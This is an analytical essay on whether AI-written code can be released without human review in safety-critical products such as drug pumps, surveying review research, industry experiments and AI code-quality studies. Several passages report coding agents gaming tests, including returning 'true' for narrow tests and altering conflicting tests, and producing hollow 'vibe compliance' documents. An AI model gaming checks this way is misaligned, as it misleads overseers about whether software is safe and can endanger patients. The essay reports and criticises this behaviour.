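# Using AI-Written Software in Safety-Critical Sectors Without Human Code Review

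## Safety-critical software and the proposal to stop reading it

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. The term is sometimes extended to software whose failure can cause severe financial loss or damage to infrastructure, such as the software used in banks and power grids. The teams that build safety-critical software have long relied on code review, in which a person other than the author reads the source code to find faults before release. A coding agent is a large language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input, and it can produce a large program faster than anyone can read it. Some software teams have responded by releasing code that no person has read. Whether anyone could justify doing the same in an aircraft or a hospital depends on what code review achieves and what other evidence could replace it.

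In an airliner with electronic flight controls, software turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and a fault at a bad moment may leave the crew only seconds to react. A drug pump pushes medicine into a vein at a set rate, and its software should reject any rate above a safe maximum. If it accepts one, the patient gets an overdose. A fault in a payment system can send a payment twice or stop shops from taking cards for a day. The harm in finance is usually lost money, which a bank can often refund.

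That last difference matters a lot. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Seemann (2026) sorts errors roughly by whether anyone can put them right afterwards. A misapplied discount is benign because the shop can apologise and pay. Seemann also counts a traffic signal stuck at red as benign, though a traffic engineer might disagree. At the other end are the errors behind the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which cost 327.6 million dollars, and the fatal overdoses given to patients by the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The Therac-25 overdoses were caused by a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

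### Requirements, verification and validation

A requirement is a statement of what the system must do or must never do. For the pump, one requirement might be that it never exceeds the maximum dose the pharmacist has set. A specification describes the required behaviour precisely enough to test or prove code against. It must also cover details that the requirement leaves open, such as whether the maximum applies per hour or per day, and what should happen to a dose already under way when a nurse lowers the limit.

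Verification means checking that the software meets its requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements describe what people need in real use. Software can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the pharmacist's maximum dose is suitable for adults but the ward treats infants, software that correctly enforces that maximum will still permit an overdose. Engineers call all the evidence and argument that justifies relying on a system assurance. Code review contributes mostly to verification, although a reviewer who knows the ward may also notice a missing requirement.

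### Code written by AI and AI inside a product

Companies can use AI as a tool for developing safety-critical products or put an AI model into the product itself, and the rules for these uses differ. BioT, a medical-technology firm, advises manufacturers to separate them in their quality systems. Software developed with AI tools is still conventional software, but manufacturers have to treat a model inside a device as a regulated function.

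Software from the clinical AI company UpDoc is an example of a product with a model inside it. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared what the company calls the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate devices of this kind. The concern with these devices is how the model will behave with the next patient, and nobody can determine that by reading source code.

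Unread code raises a different problem. The agent finishes its work before release, and the result is an ordinary program. A person could read it, test it and prove things about it, but the team decides not to read it. Some products raise both problems.

### Four degrees of reading

People who argue about "not reading the code" often have different practices in mind. At least four are in use.

The strictest approach is to read every line. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025), a legal analysis of AI-written software, argues that people should manually review and test all code before deployment, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

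A looser practice is to read only the critical parts. Osmani, a software engineer at the AI company Anthropic, describes how this works there in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026). Nearly every change gets an automated review, and a person approves what goes in, deciding how closely to look based on how sensitive the affected part of the system is. Osmani helps build a coding tool and says that this is not a neutral position.

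Other developers read only the specifications and tests. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) has the agent derive plain-language tests from each specification before it writes any code. The agent then turns those tests into a script that runs without the language model, so the model cannot invent a passing result. Bouchery concedes that the script's result "is only as good as the test", and keeps the code readable in case someone has to inspect it.

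The last possibility is to read none of the code. This is what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy originally meant by "vibe coding", which he described as forgetting "that the code even exists". According to Kemper, the user then controls quality only by giving the agent further prompts.

The last two practices produce only unread code, meaning code released without any person having read it. Reading only the critical parts also produces a good deal of it. If nobody intends to read the code, it may in time become too hard for people to read. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, a column on software development, quotes the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, who no longer thinks human readability is the goal. Fowler noticed that in Huntley's own example, a language model explains a function by translating it into another programming language. People may therefore go on reading code in a version made for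 them, though someone would have to check that the translation matched the program that runs.

### Teams that have stopped reading

Using AI to write code is now common. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study which found that verification has not kept pace. However, fewer teams say they ship AI-written code without reading it.

StrongDM, a software company, states the proposal most plainly. In February, its co-founder McCarthy (2026) published two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. One forbids people to write any of the code, and the other forbids them to review it. McCarthy had started a three-person team to work this way in July 2025, after noticing that newer models tended to build on correct work during long tasks, whereas older ones had accumulated errors. The team's agents work from specifications and "scenarios",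 which describe what a user should be able to do. The team often stores the scenarios outside the codebase because agents can game tests. StrongDM therefore probably belongs with the teams that read specifications and tests, even though its rules sound as if it reads nothing. One of its public releases contains no code, only three documents that specify a program in enough detail for the user's own agent to build it.

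StrongDM's software manages user permissions across connected services. The developer Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed, but remarks in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that security software is the last thing one would expect anybody to build with unreviewed AI-written code. Willison also balked at McCarthy's suggestion of spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on running the models. Both accounts describe a method but give no fault rate or record of the software in service.

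*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports a larger experiment at OpenAI, in which a team of three engineers, later seven, produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any of it by hand. Engineers could review changes but did not have to. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users at the company. Lopopolo explains that the team let changes through with few obstacles because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where work moves slowly.

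The statement that drew most attention came from Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write code for other people to read. On 23 July 2026 Martin posted that his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents", because he could not otherwise benefit from their speed. Instead, he surrounded the agents with constraints. Seemann reproduces the list, which includes several kinds of test, quality metrics, and mutation testing, a technique that plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests detect them. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes a post in which Martin wrote that he did not review an agent's code for the same reason that he did not review the output of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026) describes a reaction split into two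 camps, one that insisted on reading every line and one that called reading code a bad habit.

Martin's position then shifted. On 19 August he wrote that controlling the agents was hard work, "even though I barely look at the code" (quoted in Goldsmith 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). By mid-September he thought the agents had improved so much that his elaborate constraints were no longer needed (Fowler, *Fragments*, 16 September 2026). Some readers took this as a retreat. He had retreated from the constraints, but he had not gone back to reading the code. This is a problem for anyone hoping to copy the method in a safety-critical setting, because the constraints were the evidence for trusting unread code. Without them, only one experienced programmer's trust in the agents remains, and Fowler complains that Martin's posts were short on detail even before this change.

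None of this is a regulated safety product. The closest published example is *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that builds FDA-regulated software. It calls code that no human has read "Dark Code" and argues against the many regulatory consultants who think such code could never win clearance. But its worked example is hypothetical. In it, cardiologists have an AI write a program that detects early heart failure. The consultancy then documents the requirements, analyses the hazards, and adds a wrapper that rejects bad input and checks that the output is within expected bounds. It keeps most of the AI's code and includes human review as a defined acceptance step. The device developer StarFish Medical also keeps code reviews and has people inspect each change that an AI makes.

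There seems to be no publicly documented case of a regulated safety product built from AI-written code that no one has read. Such a product may still exist. Innolitics notes that the FDA sees documents and test evidence but never the code, and a manufacturer has little reason to advertise that nobody read it.

### The argument for unread code

Nobody has set out the argument in full for safety-critical work, but its parts appear across the writing above. Together they form five premises.

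1. Reading finds only some faults, and it cannot keep pace with agents. Seemann's first reaction to Martin was to ask how anyone could know that unread code is correct, and the second was to recall that looking at code "was never foolproof" either. As for pace, Osmani says that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Fowler's *Fragments* of 21 July 2026 gives the main finding of an industry retreat in similar terms: the bottleneck is now verification, and no longer the writing of code.

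2. AI-written code is no worse than human code. Seemann borrows the standard from the debate over self-driving cars, where the system has to be better than the human one and need not be perfect. Seemann does not say that agents have got there, only that nothing seems to rule it out.

3. Tests, AI reviewers and proofs can supply the missing evidence. A formal proof, in this context, is a mathematical proof, checked by a program, that code satisfies its specification for every input the specification covers. A careful human reader cannot offer that.

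4. Regulators can accept that evidence. Innolitics argues that no code is compliant in itself, whoever wrote it, and that compliance lies in the evidence around it. The consultancy points out that the FDA has cleared devices built in short, repeated cycles, a way of working that many in the industry had expected it to reject.

5. Developers can contain the faults that remain, and someone can answer for them. A small separate program might watch the pump and stop it before it passes the limit. On responsibility, Osmani, who expects line-by-line reading to disappear from most software, still wants a named person to own every decision to release.

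The premises are not equally important. If AI-written code turned out somewhat worse than human code, strong enough evidence from tests and proofs could make up for it. If that evidence is unavailable, the poor quality of human review is little reason to drop it, since a weak check is still better than none. The fourth premise is different in kind because a regulator can reject good evidence or accept bad evidence.

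### The case against

Opponents argue first that a person reading code can notice problems that the proposed substitutes would miss. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, and proofs cover only the specification somebody wrote. A person reading the pump's code may wonder what happens if the battery dies halfway through a dose, even if no document mentions batteries. Seemann, who is sympathetic to unread code, grants that the most common mistake in test-driven work is failing to write a test. Kemper makes the same complaint about automated security testing, which checks against predefined standards and can miss complex or new problems.

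Safety engineers value independence, the degree to which a checker's mistakes are unrelated to the author's. When agents write the code, the tests, the reviews and the documents, the same misunderstanding can appear in all of them, so they will seem to confirm one another. McCarthy reports that StrongDM's agents, when given narrow tests, soon began writing code that simply returned "true". Kemper fears that an agent can similarly produce a risk assessment that has all the expected headings but reflects nothing real, which she calls "vibe compliance". *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* calls it "a short trip to madness" to have one agent write code and another review it.

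Opponents also reject the comparison with a compiler, because a compiler translates a program that a person has already made exact, while an agent fills the gaps in an inexact request by guessing. As Osmani says, an agent also does not reliably give the same answer twice, so nobody can certify it the way engineers certified older code generators. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) adds that a language model lacks information about the context in which its users work, which for the pump's agent includes the ward. In *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?* (2026), Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, traces good developers' caution to experience of this sort, which has taught them that "built isn't the same as working in production".

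Kemper was writing in September 2025 about weaker agents than today's, and she allowed that language models could not do the job "yet". Some of her objections may fade as models improve, such as the one about invented names of software packages, which attackers can register and fill with malware, but her objection about speed will remain. Martin stopped reading code to preserve the agents' productivity, which has no bearing on whether the code is safe. A pump maker whose reviewers cannot keep up could instead have the agents write less. OpenAI's team could let changes through unread because it could soon fix whatever broke, but fixing a pump's software does not undo an overdose the patient has already had.

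## What human code review finds and what it misses

The first premise is that human reviewers find only some faults and cannot read code as fast as agents write it. How well each claim holds depends on the kind of review. "Code review" can mean a procedure that occupies four people for days or a look at a colleague's change between two meetings, and results for one do not apply to the other.

### Formal inspection

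The slow kind of code review began at IBM. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure for a team of about four. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the inspection with the program's designer, the coder who implemented the design, and a tester. If one person did several of these jobs, other programmers take the vacant roles, so some of the team are new to the code.

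Each member first studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, using a checklist and a ranked list of the errors found in recent inspections. One question on Fagan's checklist for designs asks whether an interruption could destroy a queue while the program is changing it, which is close to the kind of fault behind the Therac-25 overdoses. When the team meets, one member, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud at about 150 lines an hour, covering every branch at least once, while the rest look for errors. The moderator records each error with its type and severity, and nobody looks for solutions. Sessions are limited to two hours because teams find fewer errors after that, and a team holds at most two a day. The coder then corrects every recorded error and the moderator checks the corrections. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

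In Fagan's most striking result, inspections found 82% of all the errors ever found in a 4,439-statement business program written by two programmers at the insurer Aetna. Unit tests, which exercise small pieces of a program separately, found the other 18%, and six months of use revealed no more. This was one small program, and the 82% combines inspections of the design and the code, so reading the code alone probably found less. About half the errors the inspections found were logic errors, mostly missing logic, which gives some support to the opponents' claim that a reader can notice what the author left out. The Aetna team read several times faster than Fagan advised for operating systems, which suggests that the right pace depends on how complex the code is.

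Later work supports slow reading but not every part of Fagan's inspection process. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and the other of 246. Reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer caught more than half the defects in the code, and pace mattered even after allowing for differences in ability. These reviewers were checking their own programs, so the figure excludes any further defects that another reader might have found. The inspection meeting seems to matter less than Fagan thought. He reported that teams found most errors in the meeting, but later researchers found that individuals had already caught most of them while preparing. In an experiment covering 88 inspections at Lucent, varying the number of readers and teams did not significantly change the rate at which they found faults.

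The amount of code under review may also matter. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* presents a study by SmartBear, which sells review tools, in which reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to review at once.

NASA recommends peer review or inspection for all safety-related software components. This evidence supports that advice, but even careful inspection misses a good share of the faults, so other methods are needed to catch them.

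### The quick review of today

Most teams now review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. After the author submits one, one or more colleagues read the changed lines on screen when they have time and leave comments. The author responds, and someone approves the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a lightweight alternative to inspection. This kind of review usually has no moderator or meeting, and nobody sets a reading rate.

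Human code review mostly improves things like a program's structure and documentation, rather than its behaviour. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification by Beller in which about 15% of the changes that came out of review corrected what the program did. Other counts put that share nearer a quarter. Neither figure is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many functional faults the reviewers missed.

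A member of the OpenSSL team missed the Heartbleed bug when reviewing the change that introduced it. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's web servers. At the end of 2011, a contributor added a minor feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The sender transmits a short message and states its length, and the receiver sends the same message back. The new code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the server's secret keys. The team released the faulty version in March 2012 and fixed it in April 2014.

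The Heartbleed fault in the OpenSSL library is obvious to anyone who asks where the program checks the length. A reader who only follows the code sees lines that work, because the fault is a missing check. Neel Mehta of Google says he found it by going through the library line by line. The security company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time while working on a testing tool. Heartbleed is therefore evidence against relying on quick review, but it also supports keeping slow review rather than ending human review altogether.

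### The cost of reading everything

One reader working at 200 lines an hour needs 4,000 hours to read a program of 800,000 lines. At Fagan's limit of four hours a day, that is 1,000 working days, or more than four years. A full inspection takes far more work, since four people each prepare at 125 lines an hour and then go through the code together at 150. The total is about 47,000 person-hours, not including time for fixes.

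OpenAI's team produced about a million lines of code in five months. Seven engineers reading four hours a day throughout would have covered only about 600,000 lines, with little time left to direct the agents.

So the premise is right about programs of this size, but it is much less convincing for a small device. If the drug pump's software had 50,000 lines, one reader would need 250 hours, or about three months at four hours a day, and a manufacturer could plan for that. Repeated rewrites are a harder problem. An agent can rewrite a large part of a program in an afternoon, and a team that applied Fagan's 5% rule would have to start reading again each time. The manufacturer could freeze the code before the inspection and allow only small changes afterwards, but it would lose some of the agent's speed.

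### Reading what an agent wrote

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents in open projects and found that 61% received no review. AI tools alone reviewed more than half of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total. In projects that received both human-written and agent-written changes, the human-written ones went without review slightly more often (35%, against 29%). But among the changes that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 25% of the human-written ones and only 8% of the agents'.

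Developers say they review AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61% reported demanding more evidence for AI-written changes. When still unsure about a change, 19% said they would block approval if a human wrote it, and 44% if AI did.

Reviewers may examine AI agents' code less closely as they get used to it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code in 2025. Reviewers approved 28% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the same months, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the increase. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation.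 They acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their work, but they had no measure of code quality to determine whether this was the case.

In an experiment that held the code constant, Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. The readers spent longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was complex, but their eye movements did not show that they read them more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score how many the readers found.

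*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026) scored the decisions of 385 participants. It found no support for an effect from labelling a proposed revision as human-written or AI-written, but participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was hard to follow.

Reviewers also judge code by who submits it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which the author's job title affected ratings but disclosing AI use did not. Seniority is a poor guide to code quality when a senior engineer submits code that an agent wrote. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the scrutiny once reserved for an intern's code.

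Perhaps the most worrying result concerns people who read specifications and tests instead of code, as Bouchery does. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions about short functions were correct. An assertion is a line stating what must be true of the function's result. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, and were equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than having no explanation. The assertions came from models that are now years out of date. Newer models should write fewer incorrect assertions, but people won't necessarily be better at spotting those that remain.

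Fatigue is likely to make all this worse. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% felt more drained by it and 24% disagreed. They also encountered oversized changes more often, and 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". Another described a team that accepted an AI-written fix to a mail program before realising it would have broken how everyone viewed mail nearly all the time. These are self-reports from a single company, but they are consistent with the approval records. Most respondents (71%) also said their attention had moved to higher-level matters such as design and intent. That may be a good use of their time, but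 reviewers don't find a missing length check by thinking about design and intent.

### A trial in car software

Few of these studies deal with safety-critical work. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at AUMOVIO, which supplies electronics and software to car makers. The assistant in the trial has separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. The verifying tool checks code against rules modelled on the industry's coding standards. Developers can run it themselves on any code, so they don't have to rely on an agent to start the check.

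Nine volunteers used the assistant on live projects for two weeks. The verifying tool got four votes for most used, and the other tools got three each. The volunteers also ran the verifying tool on their own code. Five said the output conformed to the rules most of the time, and one said it always did. These results all come from a survey. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not record how much of the generated code the developers kept, or whether it worked.

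The AI assistant's best configuration averaged 1.22 violations of C coding rules per function, while code that AUMOVIO's engineers had already shipped in vehicles averaged 2.45. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI wrote better code. The checker only checks for surface patterns, such as a test that a memory address is valid before the program uses it. Human programmers often leave that test out because another part of the program already guarantees that the address is valid, and the checker counts the omission as a violation. Unlike the checker, a reader who knows the whole program can tell whether the test is needed. Zinovyeva's team still wants qualified engineers to review everything the assistant produces.

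### Knowledge, deterrence and responsibility

Besides finding faults, code review teaches the reviewer about code that somebody else wrote, so that more than one person can repair it later. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that reviewing now feels less like mentoring. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and therefore hesitated to hand it to an agent.

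Review also deters sabotage, because a programmer who wants to plant a back door has to get it past a colleague. Attackers can still succeed. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The attacker had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer and had hidden part of the malicious code in test files, which people seldom read. With an AI agent, the danger would come from anyone who can tamper with its instructions or the material it works from, and if nobody reads the resulting code, that attacker no longer has to fool a person.

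Finally, review puts a person's name on the decision to accept a change. Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, note that trust in review has traditionally rested on shared context and identifiable contributors. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, about twice the share for human-written ones. A company can name a responsible person without asking them to read the code. Seemann imagines a judge who cannot send a language model to prison but can sentence whoever signed off the release. But someone who signs off without reading the code is vouching for software they know only through reports. Already, 49% of the people Newman and colleagues surveyed say they more often meet authors who cannot explain their own changes, while 26% say they meet them less often.

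### Reading only the critical parts

The difficulty with selective reading, which seems like the natural compromise, is deciding which code is critical. If 5% of an 800,000-line program is critical, one person can read that part in 200 hours, and a team of four can inspect it formally in a little over 2,300 hours.

An obvious method is for the pump's makers to list the ways it could injure a patient and trace each one to the code that could cause it. That includes the code that enforces the dose limit and the code that displays the dose, since a nurse may act on a wrong figure. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output, and how observable that output is. A criterion like the last one would help here. Anyone can see a garbled menu, but a race condition may stay hidden until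 it hurts somebody, so reviewers' hours are better spent on faults that nobody would notice in time.

But ranking code by the importance of its job would have failed with Heartbleed. Anyone sorting OpenSSL's parts that way would have put the encryption routines at the top and the heartbeat near the bottom, even though the heartbeat could reach the memory that held the keys. Selective reading therefore depends on how well the parts are separated. Some processors can block one part of a program from accessing another's memory, and some programming languages prevent most accidental access. With such a barrier in place, people can read the critical part, the barrier, and whatever data crosses it. Without one, any line might be critical, so choosing which 5% to read is guesswork.

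Newman and colleagues found that 25% of developers who use AI for code review have it prioritise the changes within a pull request, and 13% have it prioritise whole pull requests. This is a reasonable way to order a day's work but a riskier way to decide which code nobody will read, because an agent that got the hazard wrong when it wrote the code may get the risk wrong in the same way. For the pump, engineers would do better to mark the critical parts before the agent starts and make sure it cannot change which parts are marked.

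## How reliable AI-written code is

Seemann's standard, that AI-written code need only be as good as human code, is hard to test because few studies measure both kinds of code on the same work, and many of the models in those studies are already out of date. Reliability also has several parts. Code can do what its author asked and still let an attacker in, or it can follow every coding rule and not work.

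### Everyday changes to a large program

The best comparison with human programmers comes from Microsoft, which used GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the .NET runtime for ten months, up to March 2026. The runtime, which has about 14 million lines of code, runs every program written for Microsoft's .NET platform, including large financial systems. The agent worked only when a maintainer asked it to. Maintainers accepted 67.9% of its changes, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft's own staff and 79.7% of those from outside contributors. The agent's acceptance rate rose from 42% in the first month to about 71% in the last few months, which Microsoft attributes largely to its staff learning which tasks to assign and how to describe them.

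Maintainers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 accepted changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). This somewhat supports the premise that AI-written code is no worse. But with only three reversions, the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%. The count also leaves out faults that someone fixed with a later change, and Microsoft gave the agent narrower tasks than people chose for themselves.

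More importantly, these figures compare reviewed AI code with reviewed human code, so they can't show how reliable unreviewed AI code is. The 535 AI changes had passed review, and maintainers had turned down another 253. Nobody knows how many reverts there would have been if Microsoft had merged all 788 without review.

Some of the rejected changes were well coded, but the requests behind them were mistaken. In one case, an engineer assigned the agent to make the runtime reject certain patterns in regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The agent made the change cleanly and altered the existing tests that conflicted with it. When the engineer read the altered tests, he or she realised that the old behaviour was deliberate and dropped the change. A team that checked only whether the tests passed would have released it.

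In October 2025 the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5. Current models are much stronger and would probably have more of their changes accepted, but no one has published a similar comparison for them.

### Security flaws

The widely quoted claim that about 45% of AI-written code contains security flaws comes from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding such flaws. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks in Nearly Half of All Development* (2025), Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models and found a flaw in 45% of cases. Veracode's latest repeat of the test, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026), puts the figure at 44%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, failing 32% of the tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max did worst, failing half.

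What the figure means depends on how Veracode chose the tasks. As Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) explains, each task asks the model to complete a function from a comment describing what it should do, and every function has both a secure and an insecure solution. Veracode's own scanner then looks for one of four flaws:

- SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query
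- cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open
- log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's log
- weak encryption

The 44% figure is the failure rate on tasks that Veracode picked because they invite a particular mistake. People often wrongly quote it as the share of all AI-written code that is insecure.

The average also combines very different results for different vulnerabilities. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models produced secure code 83% of the time where SQL injection was the risk and 87% where it was weak encryption, but only 15% of the time for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. The overall failure rate would have been about 15% if Veracode had tested only the first two vulnerabilities, and over 85% if it had tested only the last two.

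None of the four is the kind of memory error that caused Heartbleed, and memory errors are a major worry in a small device programmed in C. The 44% is therefore of very little use in judging the drug pump itself, though it is more relevant to the hospital web page that displays the pump's readings.

Veracode tested the models on their own, not as part of agents, and didn't ask them for secure code. An agent that could run a security scanner and fix the flaws it found would presumably do better. Human programmers didn't attempt the same tasks, so the figure can't show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

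Veracode's average pass rate was 55% in its first report and is 56% now, although models improved enormously at other programming work over that period. This trend should bother supporters of using unread code. Greater capability alone apparently does not make models write more secure code, at least when nobody mentions security. Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder, advises companies to treat AI-written code like any unreviewed code: "scan it, fix it, and never ship it blind." Wysopal has a commercial interest in this advice because Veracode sells scanners, but the advice fits the data.

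### The coding rules for embedded systems

Programmers write much of the software inside devices such as pumps and brakes in C, a language that gives them direct control of memory but leaves the result of many mistakes undefined. If a program reads past the end of a list, it may crash, or it may keep running with whatever number happened to be there.

MISRA C is a set of rules that restricts or forbids the riskier parts of the C programming language. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association wrote it for cars, and makers of other safety-critical products have adopted it. Programmers may never break a mandatory rule. They may break a required rule if they justify the exception in writing, and they should normally follow the advisory rules. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, can check many of the rules.

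*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a student report from Middle East Technical University in Ankara, tested six AI systems on two small C routines, which each system wrote three times. Öztop ran the tests in December 2025 and told every system that its code must comply fully with MISRA C. One routine calculates a checksum, a number used to check whether data has changed in transit. The other performs an encoding called COBS, which removes every zero byte from a message so that a zero can mark where the message ends. COBS requires much more memory handling than the checksum.

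The checksum caused little trouble. Gemini 3 Pro broke a single advisory rule across its three files, and every system except GitHub Copilot produced working code at the first attempt each time. On COBS the results were worse:

| System | Average rule violations per file | Files that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
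| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Claude had the fewest violations and the fewest working files. In both of its failures, the code added extra zeros to the output, although the purpose of the encoding is to remove zeros. GPT-5.2's code always worked, but it included a decoder that nobody had requested, which gave the analyser more code to flag. In a regulated product, somebody has to justify the presence of unrequested code.

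With three attempts per system, the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 could easily be luck. A team can't use the number of rule violations to estimate whether code works, or the reverse. The number is also a crude measure of safety, because every violation counts equally. Of the 132 violations on COBS, 68 were of an advisory rule against leaving a function early, a practice many C programmers consider good style. Three others involved calculating an address outside valid memory, a mistake that could corrupt the pump's dose.

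Öztop's study had no human baseline. The AUMOVIO trial did, and the AI's code had fewer violations than shipped human code, but the trial's checker also had trouble distinguishing harmless violations from dangerous ones. Öztop concludes that language models are not yet suitable for writing safety-critical code that no person touches. Thirty-six files from models that are now a year old are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The models also had no access to the analyser. An agent with access could keep editing until no MISRA violations remained, but that would not show whether the pump delivered the right dose.

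### Two large rewrites

Small routines don't show how well agents handle a whole program. Programmers long regarded rewriting a working program from scratch as one of the worst mistakes a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). In 2026, agents made such rewrites cheap enough for several companies to try. Two of them translated very large programs into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors before the program can run.

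Bun, which Anthropic owns, runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator used about 64 simultaneous copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of its code into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes reading much of the new code alongside the old and having other copies of Claude review every line. Bun is therefore an example of code that humans have only partly read, written by one of the strongest models tested this way.

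By early July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, or things that the rewrite broke, and the team had fixed them all. The Rust version had about 780,000 lines, or roughly 41,000 lines per known regression. The rewrite also helped remove 128 bugs in the last version written in Zig, the old language.

This is an impressive result, but the conditions were very favorable. The old program served as an exact specification for the new one. Bun also had a test suite that makes over a million checks and, because it was written in a third language, ran unchanged on both versions. Software for a new drug pump would have neither an old program to copy nor an existing test suite. Sumner's count covers only the eight weeks after the merge, before the first stable release, and it excludes faults that Claude copied from the old code, because those aren't regressions.

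Most of the regressions came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion. Claude translated one assertion into a Rust line that looks the same, but the compiler deletes that line and the code inside it from the version users receive. The deleted code included a step Bun needed to update web pages during development. Everything worked in the developers' test builds, but the step was missing from the release.

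Another regression would have been much easier for someone reading the code to spot. Claude had used a temporary number and noted in a comment that a later phase of the work would supply the real one, but that never happened. The temporary number cut how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Small projects never reached this limit, but Bun crashed on some large ones that did.

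Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code in July and found the unreleased version inside. Bun (2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, with fixes for more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) listed another 166 on 10 October. Many of the issues in the larger total are older than the rewrite, so neither number measures how many faults the rewrite introduced.

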